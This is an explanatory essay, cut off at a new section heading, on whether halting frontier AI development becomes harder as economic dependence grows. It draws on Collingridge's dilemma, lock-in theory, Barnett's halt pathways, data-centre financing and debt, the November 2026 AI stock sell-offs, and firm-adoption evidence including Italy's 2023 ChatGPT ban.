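# Why halting frontier AI becomes harder as economic and military dependence grows

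## The claim, and what "halting" would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the work of building its successors. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to be able to stop that work, at least temporarily, because they think future models could do harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Many of them also argue that the longer development continues, the more money, military capability, daily work and political influence will depend on it, making a later stop more disruptive and less likely. The rival view is that the dangers also become easier to see with time, and that a public which has watched AI cause damage or take jobs will support measures it would refuse today. Dependence and public support for a halt may both be growing, in which case the outcome depends on which grows faster.

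### What a halt is, and who could order one

Companies create and improve a model by training it, a long computation on a very large number of chips. Running the finished model to serve users is called inference, and it needs far less equipment. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that favours a halt, writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. He says a single cluster of only a few GPUs can run the finished model.

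A halt is an enforced stop to the development of more capable frontier models. It can be indefinite or temporary, and people usually call a temporary halt a pause. It can leave existing models in service, as most proposals would. An early halt begins before AI has become important to the economy, the military or AI research itself, and a late halt begins after. No single date separates the two, since AI will become important to a software firm years before it becomes important to a farm.

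A company can halt only its own training. *Pause For Thought*, a survey of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI risk, describes how a leading laboratory might do this alone and work on safety research until its competitors had nearly caught up. A national government can impose a halt on every company in its territory and refuse to export chips to countries that carry on. But it cannot force those countries to stop, and it risks falling behind them if it slows down alone. Barnett therefore thinks lasting restraint requires several governments, with the United States and China at the centre.

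Under the regime he has in mind, states would prohibit any training run above a set amount of computation, gather all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that makes training cheaper or easier to hide. Each state would let the others check that it complied. Slowing or steering development would need much the same measures as stopping it.

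### Two meanings of "harder"

"Harder" can mean that a halt would cause greater losses, or that it is less likely to happen. People on both sides conflate the two. Yet a halt in 2030 could cause ten times the losses of a halt today and still be more likely, if by then the danger looked a hundred times worse. Evidence that the losses are growing is therefore not by itself evidence that a halt is becoming less likely.

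Likelihood also has two parts. For a halt to succeed, somebody with authority must decide on it, and it must then hold:

P(successful halt) = P(decision) × P(it holds, given the decision)

Economic and military dependence (the loss that people, firms or states would suffer if AI services or AI progress stopped) mainly affects the decision to halt. Whether the halt would hold depends more on the number of untracked chips in the world. The two questions are connected, since a president who expects a ban to fail has little reason to accept the losses it would cause.

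### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a technology's early years, society can still change it easily but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

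Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the motor car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the pollution, but changing the car means changing many other things that have grown up around it.

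That interdependence is Collingridge's main reason why the late stage is so difficult, but not his only one. Genus and Stirling emphasise that once competing firms or states all picture the future in terms of one technology, they race to advance it and stop looking at alternatives. They also list the features that Collingridge associated with inflexible technologies: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and reliance on specialised infrastructure. Frontier data centres fit that description rather well. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts more weight on the groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

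Collingridge's remedy was corrigibility, meaning that decision-makers should prefer options whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much of it to buy without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. He also thinks the dilemma overstates our ignorance, because foresight is a matter of degree. Someone looking at the electric car in 1990 could predict its effects much better than someone looking at the petrol car in 1908. There may be some years between knowing too little and acting too late when the evidence is good enough and control is still affordable.

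Croy's objection matters a good deal for AI. People named the feared harms well before any of the worst had happened, so the early difficulty is more that too few people believe the warnings than that nobody can describe the danger. If a middle stretch exists, the practical questions are how long it lasts and whether anyone would recognise it at the time.

### Lock-in, and a limit of the analogy

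Economists explain why the late stage is hard to reverse with the concept of lock-in. A technology is locked in when past choices have made switching away from it very costly. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, and better arrangements were on sale within a few years. Touch typing came next, and instructors taught it on QWERTY from the outset.

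David identifies three conditions that then locked in QWERTY. A typewriter was worth more to an office if trained typists already knew its keys (technical interrelatedness). Each additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, which gave the next learner a reason to choose QWERTY (economies of scale). And a typist who had learned one layout could not easily learn another (near-irreversibility of investment). Manufacturers, by contrast, could change their keyboards at little cost, so they adapted their machines to the typists. By about 1905 the main makers of rival designs were offering QWERTY too.

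The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute this story. According to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, they found studies giving the rival Dvorak keyboard an advantage of two to six per cent at most. If that is right, typists had little to gain by switching, and their failure to switch needs no special explanation. David's mechanism may still be sound, but his keyboard example is weaker evidence for it than its fame suggests.

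Applying lock-in to AI raises a more basic difficulty, because lock-in keeps an existing arrangement in place and so would a halt to training. An office that cannot work without today's models has a strong reason to oppose switching them off, but not to insist on next year's. The claim about halting therefore also requires commitments that pay off only if the models keep improving. Barnett points to one, the data-centre construction that investors are financing on the assumption of continued progress. But money already spent on buildings and chips does not bind anyone forever. Puffert calls the durability of equipment the most trivial source of path dependence, because it ends when the equipment wears out.

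### How the argument entered the AI debate

The best-known early demand for a halt made little use of any of this. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute reports 31,810 signatures on its website. The letter's argument about timing was simple. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to have independent review before training and to limit the growth of computing power. The institute agreed and wrote, "That point is now."

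*Pause For Thought* reports that the organisers of a debate about pausing later that year could find nobody to defend a plain six-month pause, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Companies would need more than six months to prepare their next large model anyway, and chips would keep improving during the pause, so progress might jump when it ended. Several people preferred what the survey calls a surgical pause, which would start just before AI becomes dangerous, because research on controlling AI goes better with more advanced models to study. However, nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous.

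There was already an argument in 2023 that delay makes a halt harder to enforce. As training grows more efficient and computers improve, the argument went, people will eventually be able to train a powerful model on ordinary machines, and a ban on supercomputers will then achieve nothing. None of the five positions in the survey involves growing economic dependence.

In a short post, *AI pause the case for ASAP*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) revived the case against waiting. She thinks a first pause is at least as likely to increase society's willingness to pause again as to use it up. Some people fear the latter and want to save that willingness for when it matters most. She argues that a first pause would build the machinery for a second and show a public that dislikes AI but feels powerless over it that institutions can act. She adds that stopping takes time, during which development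 continues, and that it will be very late to begin once people are confident that current models are dangerous.

Readers disputed the point about practice. One compared an early pause to the Covid restrictions, which seemed to that reader to have left opponents better organised than before. Another expected a badly designed early pause to backfire, and thought pausing early was about as likely to lower the chance of pausing later as to raise it. Others complained that "pause now" could mean anything from a cap on training runs to a moratorium on data centres. This complaint is fair, and it also applies to most estimates of what a halt would cost.

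Grace's argument is about preparation and practice. Michael Dickens makes the economic argument in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (13 July 2026), which addresses people who would wait to pause until AI does most jobs at least as well as skilled humans. By then, he argues, AI would be so valuable that the temptation to continue would be intense, and industry lobbyists would fight a pause. He also gives reasons that aren't economic. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up the search for more capable AI, perhaps until one person in a garage can do what used to take a team of PhDs, and a ban on that is hard to police. Developers who plan to stop at the last minute would have to accept a certain loss to avoid an uncertain catastrophe, while under strong pressure to misjudge the risk. And such AI might transform society so much that no plan made today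 would still work.

Dickens himself raises the main counterargument, that unemployment might create enough political will to outweigh the economic incentive, and he says he hopes it does. His reasoning is plausible, but the post has no data on how quickly either force is growing.

### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett's *The Closing Window*, from August 2026, is the most systematic treatment so far. Barnett asks whether governments could still impose a halt if they came to want one, and lists fifteen developments that could remove that option. He sorts them into four groups and rates how reversible each one is.

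| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware governance | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Erosion of training thresholds | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | – |
| Dangerous models | Development of such models; their release; release of autonomous models | – | – |
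| Political feasibility | – | Societal dependence and public support; geopolitical changes | AI company influence; states' refusal of verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

(Distributed training means splitting one training run across many small clusters. Inference scaling means letting a finished model run for longer to get better results.)

Only the last group concerns politics, and dependence is one of its five items. Barnett rates societal dependence "difficult" to reverse and company influence "reversible". He gives nothing in the political group his worst rating, and three of the four pathways he considers reversible belong to it. On this account, dependence makes a halt more expensive and less popular, but the permanent losses come from knowledge that people can't unlearn and models whose deletion nobody can verify.

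The ratings are one author's judgement, and he does not argue separately for the two that matter most here. His rating of company influence as reversible looks optimistic, because his own chart of how the pathways interact shows dependence and company influence making each other worse. If firms grow powerful because the public relies on them, their power will be about as hard to undo as that reliance.

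The same chart shows the technical pathways as a separate reason for the window to close. It has no link in either direction between societal dependence and the spread of chips or cheaper training. Even if nobody came to rely on AI, smugglers could still move chips to places where no inspector would find them, and researchers could still publish more efficient training methods. Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easy to locate, but the chips outside them could cause a halt to fail even if they were a small share of the total.

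Falling computation requirements could undermine a halt even more. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model needs 10,000 GPUs to train today and all the savings go toward using fewer chips. After two years, the same model would need about 1,100 GPUs at the slow rate and about three at the fast rate. A government that banned large training runs would have to keep lowering its threshold and searching for smaller clusters. Barnett therefore thinks that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably have to cover some AI research as well.

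## Investment, debt and share prices

Most of the money in frontier AI goes into data centres, and the companies building them expect the models to keep improving. After a halt, the data centres would still exist but could earn less, so their owners and lenders would object. It is much less certain that the loss would also harm the wider economy.

### Sunk costs and surviving assets

A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. On its own it gives no reason to continue a project, which is worth finishing only if it will earn more than the remaining cost. Suppose a firm has spent $3bn on a planned $10bn data centre when it learns that a halt will limit the building's lifetime earnings to $6bn. Finishing would cost another $7bn, so the firm should abandon the project. If it had already spent $5bn, it should finish, because the remaining $5bn would bring in $6bn.

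Now suppose the data centre is complete. The owners put in $4bn of their own money and borrowed $6bn at 8 per cent, which they repay in equal yearly instalments. They expect the centre to earn $3bn a year after running costs for five years. Under a halt, customers would still pay to use today's models, but those earnings would fall to $1.2bn a year.

| Cash over five years | Development continues | Halt | Loss |
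|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders: principal | $6.0bn | $6.0bn | – |
| Lenders: interest | $1.4bn | – | $1.4bn |
| Owners | $7.6bn | – | $7.6bn |
| Total | $15.0bn | $6.0bn | $9.0bn |

Owners and lenders together lose $9bn of expected cash. The remaining $6bn repays the principal but no interest, and the owners do not recover their $4bn. In practice, lenders would probably take their interest first and write off some principal, but they would receive the same total. The $9bn loss does not include the construction cost. If a second data centre cost the same to build but its chips would be just as busy serving existing models during a halt, it would lose nothing, and its owners would have no financial reason to fight the halt.

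In practice, people let past spending sway them. The psychologist Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) by having business students play a manager who divides research money between two parts of a company. Students who had chosen one division and then learned that it had done badly gave it more in the next round than students who had inherited the same bad result from somebody else. This became known as escalation of commitment. Executives and ministers who have staked their reputations on AI may well behave like the first group. But the effect was strongest after bad news, so it probably applies more to an AI slump than to a halt in the middle of a boom.

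The larger obstacle is the $9bn loss. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) treats climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that cause warming, such as coal mines, and owners of assets that warming threatens, such as beachfront houses. Strict climate policy lowers the value of the mines, and weak policy lowers the value of the houses. Owners who could lose everything fight hardest, but the balance shifts over time because a mining company whose assets are losing value has less to spend on politics.

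Data centres and shares in AI companies are clear examples of assets that would lose value if AI development halted. Assets that lose value as it continues are harder to find. A translator's skills or a house next to a noisy data centre might qualify, but nobody holds a security whose price falls as human extinction becomes more likely. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) says that the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, such as "buy Nvidia" (the company that dominates the market for AI chips). They expect AI to become enormously powerful, and for an investor that matters more than the chance of catastrophe. Financial markets therefore create a well-funded group with an interest in continuing AI development, but no comparable group with an interest in halting it.

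### How much money, and who lent it

Capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta has grown very quickly. It was $212bn in 2024, according to *Will Artificial Intelligence Do More Harm Than Good for U.S. Growth?* (Patterson and Thakker, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). Tom's Hardware (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports $410bn for 2025 and about $725bn planned for 2026. The 2026 figure is more than 2 per cent of American GDP, although the companies spend part of it abroad. Patterson and Thakker put telecoms investment in 2000, at the height of the internet boom, at 1.2 per cent of GDP.

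Until late 2025 the largest firms paid for nearly all of this out of profits. In *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, the economist Simone Lenzu reports that their capital spending then exceeded their operating cash flow for the first time, and that they raised over $100bn of new debt. That would be about a quarter of the $410bn, but the comparison is crude because the two figures may cover different firms and the debt figure leaves out whatever the companies borrowed through other entities.

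In a typical arrangement for financing a data centre, outside investors set up a separate company, which borrows to build the centre and leases it to a technology firm. The debt is on the new company's balance sheet, and the technology firm owes only rent. Lenders can also sell securities backed by the rent payments. Lenzu counts hundreds of billions of dollars in future lease commitments that will not appear on any balance sheet for years.

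Who would lose from a halt depends on the terms of the lease. If a rich tenant must pay rent whatever happens to AI, the lender is protected and the tenant's shareholders bear the loss. The lender faces more risk if the tenant is a "neocloud", a younger company such as CoreWeave that borrows heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. Nvidia backs many of these deals. According to the news report *Investors worry the AI trade might lose Nvidia's largesse after Huang* (2026), Nvidia listed $164.5bn of financial commitments in its accounts, including an obligation of up to $105bn on an OpenAI data centre in Ohio and more than $50bn in guarantees of leases and other capacity. A halt could cut Nvidia's chip sales at the same time as its customers' creditors called on those guarantees.

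Josh Bivens, chief economist of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, is less worried about the debt. In EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.* he points out that American companies as a group could still pay for their investment out of current profits. He contrasts the crash of 2001 with that of 2008. Internet firms had raised money by selling shares, so when they failed, their shareholders lost wealth but the losses didn't spread further. The housing boom was financed by debt, and each default weakened the next lender.

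Bivens's figures cover the whole corporate sector and Lenzu's cover a handful of technology firms, so both can be right. Lenzu's are more relevant to a halt, which would hit those firms simultaneously. Lenzu adds that the same insurers, asset managers and pension funds hold the bonds, the securitised leases and the private loans, and would take losses on all of them at once. Before late 2025, the losses from a halt would have fallen mainly on shareholders. The move to borrowing is one of the few developments that tie the claim that stopping gets harder with time to a specific date.

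Households are exposed too, mostly through funds that track a share index. More than 60 per cent of Americans own shares, according to Patterson and Thakker. By October 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple made up over a fifth of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, according to *America's future could hinge on whether AI slightly disappoints* (Smith, 2025). Anyone whose pension held an ordinary index fund was therefore invested in AI, perhaps without knowing it. But most people's stakes are small, because the richest tenth of households own the great majority of shares.

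This spending also gives AI companies a reason to make others dependent on them. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, argues in Mint that the cost of training pushes AI companies to find revenue quickly. He gives the example of Ode, a joint venture through which Anthropic sends its engineers into companies outside the technology sector to get them using AI.

### AI's share of economic growth

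The fear that a halt would cause a recession rests largely on growth accounting. A component's contribution to GDP growth is its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. Bivens gives the example of data-centre construction, which grew by about 40 per cent in a year but made up only 0.1 per cent of GDP, so it added 0.04 percentage points to growth. Official statistics have no AI category, so analysts add up the categories they think AI has boosted, and their totals differ.

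Smith cites an estimate by the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics that the American economy grew at an annual rate of about 1.2 per cent in the first half of 2025 and would have grown at 0.6 per cent without AI spending. Patterson and Thakker report that investment related to data centres contributed slightly more to growth over that period than all consumer spending did, and conclude that the economy would have been growing much more slowly without AI.

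AI spending accounts for a large share of growth partly because the rest of the economy is weak. If it adds 0.6 percentage points, it makes up half of 1.2 per cent growth, but it would make up only a quarter if growth were 2.4 per cent, the average for the five years to the end of 2024.

Bivens also thinks the usual calculation credits AI with too much. He finds that software, information-processing equipment, research and development, and the construction of data centres and power plants together contributed 0.76 points in the first half of 2025. The same categories contributed 0.4 points in an average year between 2007 and 2019, when hardly anybody was building for AI, so he attributes only the excess, about 0.35 points, to the AI boom.

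Imports further reduce AI investment's contribution to GDP growth. GDP measures what a country produces, so when an American firm buys a $1m server from Taiwan, statisticians add $1m to investment and subtract $1m for imports, and GDP doesn't change. Bivens guesses that a third or more of the equipment comes from abroad. If the same share of all the excess investment were imported, AI investment would have added less than a quarter of a point to growth.

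He considers share prices more important than construction. American households own about $40tn of shares, and in his calculation a return to more normal valuations would wipe out a quarter of that, or $10tn. A common estimate is that people spend two cents less for every dollar of share wealth they lose, which would cut spending by $200bn, or 0.65 per cent of GDP. Patterson and Thakker's range works out at roughly three to five cents over one or two years, which would raise the cut to between 0.9 and 1.6 per cent.

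Bivens criticizes the hype about AI, and he doesn't think AI was keeping America out of recession when he wrote. But he estimates that the two effects together, rounded up generously, come to nearly 1 per cent of GDP, and says that losing both quickly might be nearly enough to cause a recession. His investment figures come mostly from early 2025, and the largest firms have greatly increased their spending since, so his estimate for construction is probably too low for a halt today.

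A reader asked Yglesias whether slowing AI would burst the bubble and sink the economy, so that politicians would feel forced to keep racing. He replied that people who subtract data centres from GDP are holding the rest of the economy fixed, when the labour and capital now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. Smith reports that Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, had already made a similar point about his own calculations.

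The disagreement comes down to why investment outside AI has been so weak. If data centres have been outbidding other builders for electricians, power and credit, a halt would free those resources, and some of the lost growth would come back elsewhere. If tariffs and political uncertainty are to blame, there may be nothing ready to take AI's place. Bivens mostly blames tariffs and uncertainty for the weakness in 2025. Conditions in late 2026 seem to support Yglesias's view more. Growth was holding up in November, inflation was persistent and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. In such an economy, other borrowers would want the credit that AI companies no longer used, and the central bank could cut rates if unemployment rose.

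Even so, resources take time to move. An electrician can move from a data centre to a hospital within weeks, but a factory that makes AI servers may have no other customers. Governments could soften the change with the measures Bivens recommends for any recession, such as lower interest rates and more generous unemployment benefits. A government planning a halt could prepare these measures in advance, which it can't do for an unexpected crash.

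Officials may act on the simple subtraction whether or not it is right. Yglesias suspects this reasoning led the Trump administration to present itself as the industry's greatest friend, and Smith notes that the administration has spared AI's supply chain from most of its tariffs. A president who believes AI is holding up the economy will be reluctant to stop it, even if Yglesias is right that the economy would recover.

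### The market shocks of November 2026

Two events in November 2026 gave a partial test of how much depends on AI shares. The first began when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, and investors worried that the new majority would restrict data centres. On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4 per cent, its worst day since April 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The Nasdaq-100, which contains many of the largest technology companies, lost about $2.3tn in value. Nvidia fell 9.3 per cent and its rival AMD 17.3 per cent.

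The slowdown investors feared was still largely a forecast. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity due to open in America in 2028 at risk, as CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans* reports. Bans and pauses on data centres across the country had already risen from about 20 in December 2025 to more than 500 by October 2026, according to a count by Citi, another bank, cited in Kollmann's *From Micron to AMD, AI Stocks Crater*. But demand for chips had not weakened. Two weeks after the election, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8bn, double that of a year earlier, and forecast about $130bn for the next quarter, according to RTTNews' *NVIDIA Q3 Results Surge On Data Center Strength* (2026).

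Semiconductor shares worldwide had already fallen 20 per cent from their peak before anyone voted, according to Mawson (2026) in *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms*, so the election was not the only cause. Analysts blamed the earlier fall on borrowing costs, the rapid depreciation of equipment and doubts about whether the spending would pay off. The reaction to the election therefore shows how strongly investors respond to the threat of a slowdown when they are already nervous. Calmer investors might have reacted much less.

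Shares in the biggest cloud companies had risen the day before the fall. According to CNA, investors were betting that slower construction would limit the companies' spending, and Kollmann adds that they also expected existing data centres to become more valuable. The gains didn't last, but the reasoning was sound. Limits on new building hurt chipmakers and neoclouds most, while a company that already owns many data centres may gain from scarcity. The industry might therefore not unite against every kind of restriction. A halt to training differs because it would also reduce demand for existing capacity.

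The second shock, which was unrelated to demand for AI, came on 12 November, when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, stepped down. Nvidia's shares fell about 10 per cent before trading opened, and CoreWeave's nearly 14 per cent, according to Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026). AMD and Broadcom, which sell competing chips, rose slightly, whereas a general loss of faith in AI should have lowered their shares too. Many investors seem to have worried that a new chief executive would stop financing Nvidia's customers, although congressional inquiries into Nvidia's exports also weighed on the shares.

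On 17 November, Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring Huang back. By 20 November, Nvidia's shares had fallen 47.5 per cent from their October peak and the S&P 500 had fallen 11.6 per cent from its record. The board reinstated him on 23 November, which moved the whole American market by several per cent within hours. Nvidia's shares rose by as much as 34 per cent that day and CoreWeave's by 24 per cent, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

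President Trump had urged the board to take Huang back and claimed credit when it did. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." If financial dependence shapes politics, we would expect a president to step in to steady the company at the centre of the AI boom. Trump's intervention is weak evidence of this, though, because he and Huang are close personally and it cost the government nothing. The falling market also did not stop Chuck Schumer, who leads the Democrats in the Senate, from promising investigations of the administration and of anyone "selling out our national security for financial gain".

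Most of the losses soon reversed. The S&P 500 ended November down 3.1 per cent but still up 7.3 per cent for the year, according to ANI's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence*. On a rough estimate using Bivens's method, if the market had stayed at its low point, down 11.6 per cent, households would have lost about $4.6tn and cut their spending by roughly $90bn, or 0.3 per cent of GDP. Investors still expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected a recession. The November fall therefore tested investors' confidence more than the economy. It was brief and did not reduce orders for chips and buildings, whereas a halt would last longer and would reduce those orders.

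A short voluntary delay did no visible harm to one company's shares. The Los Angeles Times' *More gains for tech stocks* (2026) reports that newly listed Anthropic rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day its chief executive said it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Other AI shares also rose that day, so it is unclear whether the delay helped.

### How quickly the chips lose their value

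AI chips cannot earn money for decades, as oil fields and railways can. Technology companies generally write off their servers over five or six years. At the start of 2025 Amazon cut the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. Some investors think the economic life of servers is less than five years. The buildings and grid connections last much longer, but they can also be used for other kinds of computing.

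A data centre's short life steadily reduces what its owners have at stake. In the example, the owners would lose $9bn if a halt came on opening day. Each year of normal operation brings in $3bn in cash and lowers the potential loss by $1.8bn, so a halt would cost them $3.6bn after three years and nothing after five.

The amount the industry would lose from a halt stays high only because firms keep building. Suppose they open one such data centre every year. Just after the newest opens, a halt would cost them $27bn across the five in service. If construction stopped but training continued, that loss would fall to $18bn after one year and $10.8bn after two. It would fall more slowly if the industry had been growing. At the 77 per cent growth that the four largest firms planned for 2026, the loss would shrink by about a quarter in the first year and by half in two. A limit on new data centres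 could therefore make a later halt to training cheaper, even if its supporters cared only about noise and electricity bills.

This counts against the idea that AI investment locks society in permanently. Investors have to renew their commitment every few years, and each renewal depends on lenders still believing in the returns. That belief can weaken quickly, as it did in November. Other kinds of dependence might outlast the chips, since office workers who have forgotten how to work without AI won't regain those skills when the hardware is retired.

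However, the short lives of chips also make their owners less willing to wait out a pause. A chip that spends two of its five years on less profitable work loses much of what it could ever earn, whereas oil left in the ground for two years can still be sold afterwards. Newer chips may also have overtaken it by the time the pause ends. Unless the pause slowed the arrival of those newer chips, which would help the old ones keep their value for longer, even a pause that everybody believed to be temporary could cost the owners of new data centres a large part of their investment.

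## How firms and public services come to rely on AI

An insurance company that uses AI to process claims but owns no data centres or AI shares has a reason to oppose a halt only if the halt would make its own work harder. Most proposals would leave existing models in service, so reliance on those models matters mainly if a halt would remove them too, or if people fear it would. Most of the available statistics measure use rather than reliance, and a firm can use AI every day but lose little if it disappears.

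### From use to dependence

Suppose the insurer has 60 clerks who each assess 15 claims a day by hand, or 900 in total. Some clerks start using a language model to draft letters. If they suddenly lost access to the model, the letters would take a little longer to write.

The company then reorganises the work so that the model reads every claim and recommends a payment, and the clerks only check its recommendations. Each clerk now gets through 45 claims a day. The company needs only 20 clerks, and it gets down to that number over several years by not replacing everyone who leaves. Half of those 20 joined after the change and have never assessed a claim from scratch. The software that sets next year's premiums now uses the model's summaries as input, and the sales staff promise customers a decision within the hour.

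Fallback capacity is the share of its work that an organisation could still do without AI. The insurer's was 100 per cent when it had 60 trained clerks. It now has 20, but only ten of them know how to do the job, so its fallback capacity is a sixth, or 150 claims a day. Switching cost is the money, time and errors it takes to move to a replacement, such as a rival company's model. It can be low even when fallback capacity is almost gone, as long as any good model can do the work.

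This insurer would have answered "yes" at every stage if surveyed about whether it used AI. The number of clerks using the model would even have fallen as the company came to depend on it.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that skills can fade quickly. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They looked only at examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, it appeared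 within months, and hospitals could not count on experienced staff to remember how to work without AI.

### How widely firms use AI

The main official measure of firms' AI use in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function, and the measured share rose from about 10 per cent to 17 per cent with the change. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains that the increase came from the new wording, because the old question had missed AI use in marketing, administration and finance. A graph that joins the two series will therefore show a false surge in adoption. Under the new question, the share stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large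 Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Most American firms are very small, so a simple count of firms understates the share of employees who work at firms using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37 per cent used it. Surveys of individuals give higher figures still. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) notes that about 41 per cent reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them presumably use a chatbot on their own initiative, in jobs that nobody has reorganised around it.

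Use also varies by industry. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* reports adoption rates of 39.7 per cent in the information sector, which includes software publishers, 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, and about 14 per cent in retail. A survey cited in S&P Global's *AI and banking* found that 54 per cent of financial companies had deployed AI by January 2025, but that they abandoned a relatively high share of their projects, which means they did not yet depend on those projects. The US Government Accountability Office's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 1,110 uses of AI at eleven agencies in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier, but this count does not show which uses an agency could do without.

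*The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, comes closer to measuring what firms would lose without AI. It found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1bn were scaling up AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), up from 27 per cent a year before. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent, so on the face of it most would lose little.

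However, profits are an imperfect guide to dependence, because firms can come to rely on AI without earning more from it. If all insurers automate their claims, competition may lead them to pass the savings on to customers as lower premiums, leaving profits where they started. Each insurer would still have only ten people who can assess a claim.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Taking AI away from people who use it is a more direct test. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, then four months old, over privacy concerns. The ban lasted about four weeks. Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, or get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location.

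Two teams studied programmers' activity on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, after Italy blocked ChatGPT, and reached different conclusions. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the first four working days of the block. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, with a small drop in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on each of the first two days. The researchers suggest that novices had been losing more time to ChatGPT's mistakes than they saved by using it.

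Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months, including the whole ban. They found that losing ChatGPT cut programmers' output by 6.4 per cent and that novices lost the most. They argue that four days are too short to see the effect, because software projects go through long cycles of design, coding and testing. That is plausible, but the length of the study may not explain the whole gap, because the teams also used different comparison countries and measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded only whether a user did anything on a given day.

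Bonabi and colleagues also found that programmers took up new programming languages 8.4 per cent less during the ban. They treat this as lost learning, which would mean that AI can build skills as well as erode them. But programmers who take up a language with ChatGPT's help may be unable to write in it without that help, in which case the drop would be a sign of dependence.

Investors reacted much more strongly than programmers. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology did about 9 per cent worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. Lost work cannot account for that. If a firm's shares were worth 15 years of profit, earning nothing for four weeks would cost it about 8 per cent of one year's profit and should lower its share price by only about half a per cent. Either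 investors expected much longer or wider restrictions, or the exposed firms had other troubles at the time. The ban did cause some disruption among financial analysts. In a later paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues report that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

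### Losing a single model

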